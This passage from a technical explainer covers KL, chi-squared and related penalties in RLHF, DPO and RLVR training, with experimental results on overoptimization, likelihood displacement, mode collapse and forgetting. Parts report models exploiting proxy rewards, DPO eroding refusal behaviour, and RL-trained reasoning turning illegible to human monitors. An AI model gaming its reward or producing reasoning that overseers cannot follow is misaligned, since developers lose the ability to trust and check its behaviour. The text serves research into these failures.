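Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to penalise the *chi-squared divergence* in place of KL:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² / π_ref(y).

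Chi-squared penalizes a policy far more heavily than KL does for making a very rare response common, because chi-squared grows with the probability ratio and KL grows with its log. In the heavy-tailed example, the first policy has a KL of 0.020 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. The second, more extreme policy has a lower KL, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion.

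A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) turns this into a guarantee. The average error under the policy can exceed the average error under the reference by at most

(standard deviation of the error under the reference) × √χ².

The bound holds for any error distribution with a finite standard deviation, including the heavy-tailed one above. To limit the gain from errors to 0.2 standard deviations, a developer would keep χ² at or below 0.04.

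The chi-squared penalty also changes the optimal policy, which now multiplies the reference's probabilities by 1 + (R − λ)/(2β), cut off at zero, instead of exp(R/β). The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because this factor grows linearly with reward, high rewards raise probabilities much less than under the KL penalty. In the A/B/C example, a chi-squared penalty set to give the same average proxy reward as a KL penalty at β = 1 cuts C's share from 12% to 6% and raises the true reward from 0.23 to 0.53.

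The method is difficult to apply to long responses because probability ratios multiply across tokens, while KL only adds. For the two-token policy and reference used earlier, a 100-token response has a KL of 19.3 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 2 × 10¹³. A few extreme samples would dominate any estimate of a number that large. Applying the penalty token by token avoids this growth, but the guarantee then no longer covers the whole response.

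### Why published values of β do not transfer

The next table lists values for models trained against learned rewards. The values from Ackermann and colleagues are the ranges they searched.

| Source | Model and task | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, news summaries | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, Reddit summaries | 0.03 |
| Ono and colleagues | Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries | 0.01 |
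| Ono and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Reddit summaries | 0.1 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries, fixed reference | 0.03–0.08 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries, reference resets | 0.2–0.4 |

The chosen β differed by a factor of ten between Pythia 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, even within one project that used the same task, gold reward model and candidate β values for both. Each model had its own proxy reward model, possibly with a different reward scale.

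Ziegler and colleagues removed that source of variation by rescaling the reward model to have a variance of 1 on text from the reference model. A response one standard deviation above average therefore has a reward advantage of 1, which equals 10β in their news task and 33β in their Reddit task.

The training algorithm can change the scale again. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, and Dr. GRPO does not. If rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.05 in standard GRPO has the same effect as 0.005 in Dr. GRPO, assuming both put the penalty in the loss.

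The reference model also differs. Ziegler and colleagues lowered the temperature of theirs, which increases the penalty on unusual tokens. When the reference is reset during training, a β of 0.3 allows more total drift the longer the run continues.

The most useful figures for reproducing a result are the KL per response at the checkpoint the developers kept, the typical response length, and the standard deviation of the reward on responses from the reference model. With these, a developer can rescale the rewards, aim for a similar divergence, and center a new sweep on the published β.

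## Setting the penalty in direct preference optimization

DPO trains without rollouts to which a KL penalty could be applied. Instead, β is part of the loss and controls how far training pushes the preferred and rejected answers apart. The KL from the reference results from that push, and a developer can measure it only by sampling from the trained model.

### What β does in the loss

Taking logs of the optimal-policy formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probability:

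R(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced π* with the policy under training and maximised the probability of the raters' choices. If raters preferred y₁, the loss for the pair is −log σ(βΔ), where

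Δ = log [π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − log [π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)].

The *margin* Δ is the amount, in nats, by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The gradient pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a strength of β · σ(−βΔ), which shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the σ(−βΔ) factor, the model could degenerate.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55, and training has moved them to −58 and −63. The log-ratios are 2 and −8, so the margin is 10 nats. At β = 0.1, this implies a reward difference of 1, or a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and the gradient still has about half its starting strength. At β = 0.5, it implies a reward difference of 5, or a 99.3% chance, and the gradient has almost vanished.

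| Margin (nats) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient strength, β = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Gradient strength, β = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |

The larger β gives the larger gradient until the margin reaches about 5 nats, after which the smaller β does. This may explain why published descriptions of β contradict each other. *TrueBrief* (2026), on faithful summarization, associates lower values with more aggressive updates, while *SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets a separate β for each pair, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with tighter anchoring to the reference. Common optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the effect of the larger β's bigger early gradients. As a result, in a run of ordinary length, the model trained with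 the smaller β usually ends further from the reference.

Drift depends on training time as well as β. If many raters judged the same pair and 80% chose the first answer, the loss would be lowest at a margin of (log 4)/β, which is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.8 nats at β = 0.5. But most pairs have only one label, and then the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses the loss (βΔ − 1)², where Δ is the margin. This loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β, so training has a finite target.

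The loss also doesn't reliably indicate drift. A margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a margin of 2 nats at β = 0.5. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports that runs can have nearly identical training and validation losses while their KL divergences differ several-fold. It concludes that developers can't use the loss to choose β or to compare runs across values of β.

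### The first comparisons with reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled pairs of generated reviews and served as the true reward, so the labels had none of the noise of human judgements. They trained GPT-2 Large with several methods in 22 runs, using β values from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and KL targets from 3 to 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps they measured the reward and the KL over whole responses. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL, even compared with PPO runs that had direct access to the classifier.

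Rafailov and colleagues then trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. PPO lost more quality than DPO as the temperature rose, and at high temperatures it could do no better than the original GPT-J. They had barely tuned β for DPO.

Human raters preferred DPO's summaries at temperature 0.25 to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of comparisons. Against the same PPO summaries, they preferred the SFT model's at 0.25 in 43% of comparisons and PPO's own at temperature 1 in only 17%. Changing the sampling temperature therefore made the preference-tuned PPO model score much lower than the SFT model it came from. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat PPO in 54% of comparisons when the instructions called for concise summaries and in 47% when they did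 not.

On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time, both at temperature 0. These early results made DPO look at least as good as PPO and much simpler. Rafailov and colleagues left for future work the question of how DPO's quality changes as the policy moves further from the reference.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

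In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. The SLiC loss is zero once the scaled margin βΔ reaches 1. The researchers sampled summaries at temperature 1 for 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 compare them with the summaries in the dataset.

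As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. With small values of β, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger models at the same β and began to get worse almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO also ended at a lower KL than the other losses for the same β, as its fixed target margin would suggest.

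Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, and their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of KL, fitted about equally well. On both curves, stopping short of the peak lowers the win rate only slightly, so a developer has good reason to save checkpoints within the first pass through the data and to prefer an early one when several have similar win rates.

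For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics did not identify the best checkpoints. A correction for length did not prevent overoptimization either. It changed the relationship between KL and win rate, and at low KL the corrected model did worse than the standard one.

### Probability outside the dataset

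Suppose raters in the A/B/C example compare only A and B and choose B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B is 1.13 times as probable as A. The loss does not depend on the probability of C, the exploit.

| | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C unchanged | 0.466 | 0.524 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
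| C dominant | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.90 | 3.83 | −1.75 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss. In reinforcement learning, the second policy would produce C in nine out of ten rollouts, and each one would incur a large KL penalty. In DPO, C's final probability depends on how updates to the probabilities of A and B affect it through the network's shared weights.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. They fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, with similar trends at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The outcome varied between repeated DPO runs, as expected when many policies minimise the loss.

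DPO can have more than one optimum when some responses are never compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique when the sampling process gives every possible response some chance of appearing in a comparison, but no preference dataset for text comes close to covering them all.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make the argument precise in *The Importance of Online Data* using *coverage*. A reference covers a policy if, for some constant C, no response is more than C times as probable under the policy as under the reference. They prove that DPO needs *global coverage*, meaning a single C that works for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs a C that works only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

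Their proof uses three responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose the DPO policy's implied rewards for those two are each 0.05 too low. At β = 0.1, their probabilities are then too low by a factor of e^(−0.05/0.1) = 0.61, and the missing 39% goes to the third response. Because the reference never produces that response, the KL is infinite. At β = 0.5, the same error moves only 10% of the probability to the third response, so a smaller β magnifies the effect of small errors in the implied reward.

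With reinforcement learning, the KL of the optimal policy cannot exceed 2R/β if all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. DPO has no such limit, because its implied reward is a log-ratio and can take any value. In practice, a language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the KL stays finite, but it can be very large.

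To fix this, Song and colleagues propose *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty on text sampled from the current policy. The samples need no labels or reward model. HyPO uses the k1 estimator as a reward, which gives the correct gradient. Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, over three random seeds.

| | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
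|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved quality and reduced drift at both sizes. But the comparison includes only one DPO result for each size, so a larger β might have achieved some of the same improvement. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data, the KL also grew less with HyPO than with DPO. They note that PPO had achieved higher win rates than HyPO, the reverse of the ranking in the original DPO experiments.

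In another experiment, only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model were trained. DPO raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of single instructions, from 26.0% to 28.4%, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval and 8.09 on MT-Bench. Its sampled penalty thus avoided almost all of the MT-Bench loss, which a developer who checked only AlpacaEval would have missed.

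### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends on how much more probable the preferred answer is than the rejected one, so it can fall even when both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. To rule out complicated causes, they trained a model in each run on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

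| Model | Preferred / rejected | Preferred word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

In the Llama run with "Yes" and "No", much of the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". In the runs with "No" preferred to "Never", it often went to "Yes". In the run with "Sure" preferred to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

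A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network places words on a scale of negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1, and computes each word's logit by multiplying its position by a single internal number. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training must lower that number. Lowering it by 2 changes the logits by −4 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". If the initial probabilities were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.004, 0.24 and 0.76. The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 2 nats, which reduces the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". At β = 0.1 the gradient still has 90% of its starting strength, so training continues in the same direction.

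For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. The score is a·b − a·a, where a is the sum of these vectors along the preferred answer and b is the sum along the rejected one. It is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs chosen by this score, and the preferred answers' probability always fell more in the groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these falls.

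The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to every unsafe prompt. They marked refusals as preferred, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were refusals or both were compliant. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and training the models to prefer one refusal over the other shifted probability towards compliant answers. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, with similar falls on test prompts.

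Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also raised the rates, but they fell again when more of the data was kept. Pairs of answers from a varied set of other models did not lower refusal rates. A developer with many near-identical pairs may therefore do better to discard most of them than to adjust β.

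But a fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always a fault. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO, which makes those answers roughly typical of its outputs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) point out that the average log-ratio on these answers is then close to −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference. In their experiments, the win rate rose as this average fell, and declined only after the average passed a certain point. Song and colleagues add that if both answers in a pair are mediocre, a policy has to lower the probability of both to produce something better. Developers can't distinguish such an improvement from a switch to harmful answers using log-probabilities on the dataset alone, so they have to generate new responses to the training prompts and check what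 has replaced the old ones.

### Choosing a range for β

The preference data gives a rough upper limit for β. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proves such a limit for a method that learns from ranked lists of answers. If the reference model gives the worse of two answers a log-probability b nats higher, the optimal policy ranks them correctly only when β is at most the difference in learned reward divided by b. GX-Chen and colleagues' tie condition gives the same limit for DPO. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, the reward difference is 1.39, so with b = 10 nats β can be at most 0.14. A developer can compute b for every pair before training and see how many pairs a given β would leave in the wrong order. The log-probabilities of long answers to the same prompt can differ by tens of nats, which helps explain why small values of β are common.

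*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also sets β from the reference model's log-probabilities. It takes the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities for every pair, then divides the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of those differences by the median to get three values of β. Dividing by the median removes the size of the differences, so the middle value is always 1, whether the typical difference is 1 nat or 100, although the paper describes the values as matched to the size of the preference signal. By the limit above, a β of 1 would be far too large for most chat data.

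Published sweeps of β often report quality but not drift. *TrueBrief* tried values from 0.2 to 0.6 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651, with the best at β = 0.5, and word-overlap scores differed even less. Without a KL or diversity figure, a developer can't tell which of these similarly scoring settings changed the model least.

The β values used earlier in training can also affect the result. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compared two training paths that ended at the same β, and the resulting models differed measurably in how strongly they preferred correct answers on fixed tests of ability. A developer who changes β during a run should therefore report the whole schedule.

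### Changing the reference or the loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) recommend using the SFT model that generated the answer pairs as the reference. For a public dataset whose SFT model is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it instead. This brings the reference closer to the data, but the KL measured during DPO excludes the drift from that fine-tuning.

Some developers run DPO in rounds, using the latest policy both to generate new pairs and as the reference for the next round. As with reference resets, each further round lowers the effective β. Generating pairs from the current policy helps with coverage. But as the model improves, more of its pairs will contain two good answers of the same kind, such as two refusals. Razin and colleagues found that such pairs can cause harmful displacement.

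*f-DPO* keeps the reference model but changes the measure of distance from it. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) consider divergences of the form Σ π_ref(y) · f(u), where u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). They prove that for several of these, including forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the reward equals β · f′(u) plus a constant that cancels when comparing the two responses in a pair. The derivative f′(u) is log u + 1 for reverse KL, which gives ordinary DPO, and −1/u for forward KL. The result doesn't cover chi-squared divergence, because its optimal policy can set a probability to exactly zero.

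The choice of divergence changes when training stops pushing down the probability of a rejected answer. If the rejected answer has fallen to 1% of its reference probability and the preferred answer's probability has not changed, the implied reward difference at β = 0.1 is 0.46 under reverse KL and 9.9 under forward KL. The gradient on the rejected answer is then about 77 times smaller under forward KL, so that answer is much less likely to disappear. Wang and colleagues report that the choice of divergence involves a trade-off between reward and diversity, and that their method achieves more reward than PPO-based methods for a given divergence.

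*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for functions f that also limit the fall in the preferred answer's probability. It proves that f must reach its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more, though this condition is not sufficient. Its proposed loss, SquaredPO, matched DPO on standard benchmarks, reduced this fall and was more robust to overoptimization. The benchmark results come from one model and one dataset.

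A simpler remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, −log π(y₁), to the DPO loss. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, this prevented the fall in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering the data did. The added term pulls the policy towards the dataset's answers rather than towards the reference, so it can increase drift if another model wrote those answers in a different style.

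SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no reference model, which saves memory and computation. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the preferred answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed amount. A pair that the starting model already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets almost no gradient, whereas in DPO every pair starts with the same weight in the gradient. But β in SimPO only scales the score, and no part of the loss measures distance from the starting model, so only the learning rate, training length and data limit drift. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis of displacement to SimPO. To measure how far a SimPO model has moved, a developer has to keep a copy of the starting model and compute the KL on fresh samples.

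## Keeping or dropping the penalty when answers are checked automatically

A reward model's errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from the reference, but a program that compares a final answer with the known one works equally well on any text. In RLVR, distance from the reference is therefore a much poorer guide to whether the reward is still valid. The stronger reason to keep a penalty is to limit changes that the checker ignores, such as a narrower range of correct answers, the loss of other skills, or reasoning that people cannot follow.

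### How far a penalty restricts a right-or-wrong reward

If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the optimal-policy formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). The table gives the resulting success rate when the penalty applies to whole responses.

| Reference model's success rate | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
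| 1% | 22% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

A small penalty hardly restricts the optimal policy, even on very hard problems. But a real run will almost never sample an answer that comes up once in a million attempts, so it can't reach that policy directly. It has to get there through intermediate changes, and the penalty applies to each of them before the reward increases.

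Long responses also make the KL penalty large even when β is small. An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over 4,000 tokens. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer, even if most of the divergence is in wording that doesn't affect the result.

### Recipes with and without a penalty

Several recent recipes omit the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it from their open model, released in 2026, to speed up improvement. He also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. The healthy OLMo 2 run he shows also had no penalty (β = 0).

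The developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, measured the effect of a small penalty. According to Lambert, one of its authors, the penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to 0.

These recipes still limit how far the policy can move from the model that generated the latest rollouts. PPO does this with the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, and typically stops reinforcing a token once its ratio leaves a band of about 0.8 to 1.2. This limit is stricter for rare tokens than for common ones. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.3% has a ratio of 3, although its probability rose by only 0.2 percentage points. One that falls from 90% to 75% has a ratio of 0.83 and stays inside the band. Lambert describes a newer method, DPPO, that instead uses an estimate of the divergence between the new and old policies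 to decide which tokens to leave out of the update. Both limits reset with each batch of rollouts, so neither caps the total distance from the original model.

Other developers have kept the penalty. ProRL, an unusually long RLVR run that Liu, Diao and colleagues described in 2025, used it and periodically reset the reference. As in the experiments with learned rewards, each reset lets the policy move further, so the penalty slowed ProRL's drift more than it limited the total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also includes a KL term, with the corrected gradient described earlier. The recipes differ in model, data and response length as well as in β, so their success does not show whether it is better to keep or drop the penalty.

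### Variety among correct answers

A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, and training tends to favour whichever one the model already samples most. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on five kinds of problem with several correct solutions. Its checker identifies which solution a response contains, so a change of wording does not count as variety. In graph colouring and in PantryPlan, where the task is to choose ingredients that meet nutritional targets, the solutions are different answers. In MathIR, a set of algebra problems, they are different routes to the same answer.

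One measure of variety is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem contain different solutions. It is 0.5 if a model splits its correct responses evenly between two solutions, and 0.18 if it splits them 90 to 10. RLVR lowered this measure in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

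A model whose answers vary less can also solve fewer problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 62.8% to 54.6% after training with Dr.GRPO.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty would help by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared the results with *replay*, their own method, which stores one correct example of each solution the model has found and trains on the stored examples equally. In the table, pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct. The unpenalised figures come from other experiments in the same paper, which used two random seeds for pass@8 and five for variety.

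| | PantryPlan: pass@8 | PantryPlan: variety | MathIR: pass@8 | MathIR: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or replay | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 | 0.816 | 0.039 |

On PantryPlan, the penalty preserved almost all the variety and gave the highest pass@8. The starting model already had a variety of 0.91 there, so staying close to it kept variety high. On MathIR, the penalty more than halved pass@8 and preserved little variety. That would be expected if the starting model seldom solved these problems, since β = 0.3 can multiply the odds of success by at most 28. In graph colouring, no value of β matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety.

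The PantryPlan result may look better than it is, because pass@8 rewards variety. A model with a pass@8 of 0.825 could have a single-answer accuracy anywhere from about 20%, if all problems are equally hard, to 82.5%, if it always solves some problems and never solves the rest. Without a penalty, only 12% of the PantryPlan training groups contained both right and wrong answers, so single-answer accuracy was probably not far below the pass@8 of 0.53. A developer whose product shows one answer per question could therefore lose accuracy by choosing β = 0.3 based on pass@8.

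A penalty does not always prevent a late collapse in accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. With all five, accuracy dropped abruptly after a long period of apparent success. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative reasoning strategies, and prove that no fixed penalty can rule out concentration on a single strategy if the reward gap between strategies is large enough relative to the penalty coefficient β.

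The proof does not rule out a larger β. If two strategies are equally common in the reference model and their success rates differ by 10 percentage points, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 makes the better one only 2.7 times as probable as the other.

### Forward KL and rehearsal

The usual alternative is a forward-KL penalty, which in theory protects answers that the reference model often gives. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested one while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to write SQL queries. Before training, they drew eight responses to each prompt from the original model. For each prompt that it solved at least six times, they saved a correct response and trained the policy to keep that response probable. On all other prompts, they trained for reward alone, with no penalty.

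The table compares this with GRPO without a penalty and GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty of strength 0.01. The model trained on BIRD, and Spider is a related SQL task. The last column is the average over six sets of math problems, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages.

| | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
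| Before RLVR | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety. Their BIRD results are evidence against this, since models solved more problems in 16 attempts when trained with the reverse-KL penalty than with no penalty. Forward and reverse KL also performed about equally on BIRD, and forward KL had a clear advantage only on Spider and mathematics.

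Even that advantage may not come from the direction of the divergence. The forward-KL method also differs from the reverse-KL baseline in its choice of prompts, and it uses only correct responses. The choice of prompts has a large effect of its own. In a variant with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, applying the penalty to every prompt instead of only the mastered ones raised the 16-attempt score on BIRD from 72.4% to 76.6%, but lowered single-answer accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without a penalty.

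The reverse-KL baseline may not have followed the reverse-KL gradient, because the k3 loss usually used in GRPO has the token-level gradient of forward KL. If the baseline used k3, the main difference between the two methods would be where their text came from. A policy that has almost stopped giving an answer rarely samples it, so a penalty computed on the policy's own rollouts has few chances to restore it. Saved responses from the original model keep that answer in the training data even when the policy rarely produces it.

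Replay works similarly, but its examples come from the run itself and can include solutions that the original model rarely gave. Saved reference responses protect only behavior the model had at the start. Developers who want to protect both original and newly learned behavior can use the two methods together, though this requires extra training on stored text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, tried to get the benefit of forward KL without stored examples. For each group of rollouts, their method gives every response a target share that rises with its reward, then trains the policy's relative probabilities to match. Two equally good answers in a group get equal targets, even if one was much more probable. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, the solutions reached 43.9% of the best known quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. The paper presents the method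 as an approximation to forward KL, but the method minimises the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's shares, which behaves much like either direction of KL when the two are close. It also can't bring back an answer that is missing from the group.

### Forgetting other skills

Reinforcement learning limits forgetting to some extent even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the closest policy in reverse KL that always succeeds is the original model restricted to its correct answers, which is log 5, or 1.6 nats, from the original. SFT on someone else's solution can require a much larger change. If the original model gives that solution a log-probability of −60, learning to produce it every time takes 60 nats.

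Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor". They found that forgetting is closely linked to forward KL measured on the new task's prompts, so a developer can estimate the risk of forgetting without data from the old tasks. According to Lambert, they traced RL's advantage over SFT entirely to training on the model's own samples. Learning from wrong answers, the other obvious difference between the two methods, had no discernible effect.

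Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also stress the role of the model's own samples. Lambert uses their work to reject the idea that SFT should forget less because it minimises forward KL. Both that idea and the mode-seeking explanation of lost variety depend on the assumption that the policy has a single peak.

Lambert also cites Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to navigate from visual scenes and then tested it with left and right in place of compass directions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

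The SQL experiment by Li and colleagues shows that this protection is incomplete. RLVR on SQL lowered the mathematics average by 8 points without a penalty and by 12 with a reverse-KL penalty. The difference between these drops is less certain than it looks, because nearly two thirds of it comes from about five problems in two small competition sets. The loss itself is more widespread, since GRPO without a penalty scored below the original model on all six sets.

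Training on saved responses avoided the loss, although those responses were also to SQL prompts. A developer who needs to preserve a model's other skills therefore has better evidence for this kind of rehearsal than for a small reverse-KL penalty. However, the evidence on mathematics comes from one model and a test that allows many attempts, so the loss may be smaller for users who see one answer.

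### Unusual language in reasoning text

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can change as long as the answer remains correct. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions." and "But forging above". The reasoning came from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that deleting illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. Such passages can therefore help the model while making its reasoning harder for people to monitor.

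Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL(P ‖ π), averaged over prompts, where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language. Nobody can compute P, but their three theorems require only that P is fixed and gives every possible text nonzero probability.

The first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited language drift. The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the starting model with probability 1/(n + 1) and otherwise writes the reasoning that is least probable in human language, followed by the most likely correct answer. Its expected reward is never lower than the starting model's. As n grows, the probability of all other reasoning approaches zero and the divergence becomes infinite.

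In the proof, an RLVR run is any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. An optimiser need not take such an odd path, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RL's Razor suggests it would take one closer to the original policy. The drift along this path also rises slowly, by at most log(n + 1). When only one response in a thousand still shows the original behaviour, the rise is at most 6.9 nats.

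The second theorem is that language drift under SFT has a finite limit, because a run that keeps reducing its loss stays within a bounded distance of a fixed dataset. But the limit depends on the largest ratio between the human and dataset probabilities of any response. If the two differ by a factor of two at each of 100 tokens, that ratio is about 10³⁰. The limit may therefore be far too large to matter, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run can drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

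Neither theorem includes a KL penalty. Adding one would also put a finite limit on drift. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal penalised policy gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. Its language drift can therefore exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. This bound is guaranteed only for the optimal policy, not for a run that stops early.

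### Does limiting drift have to limit reward?

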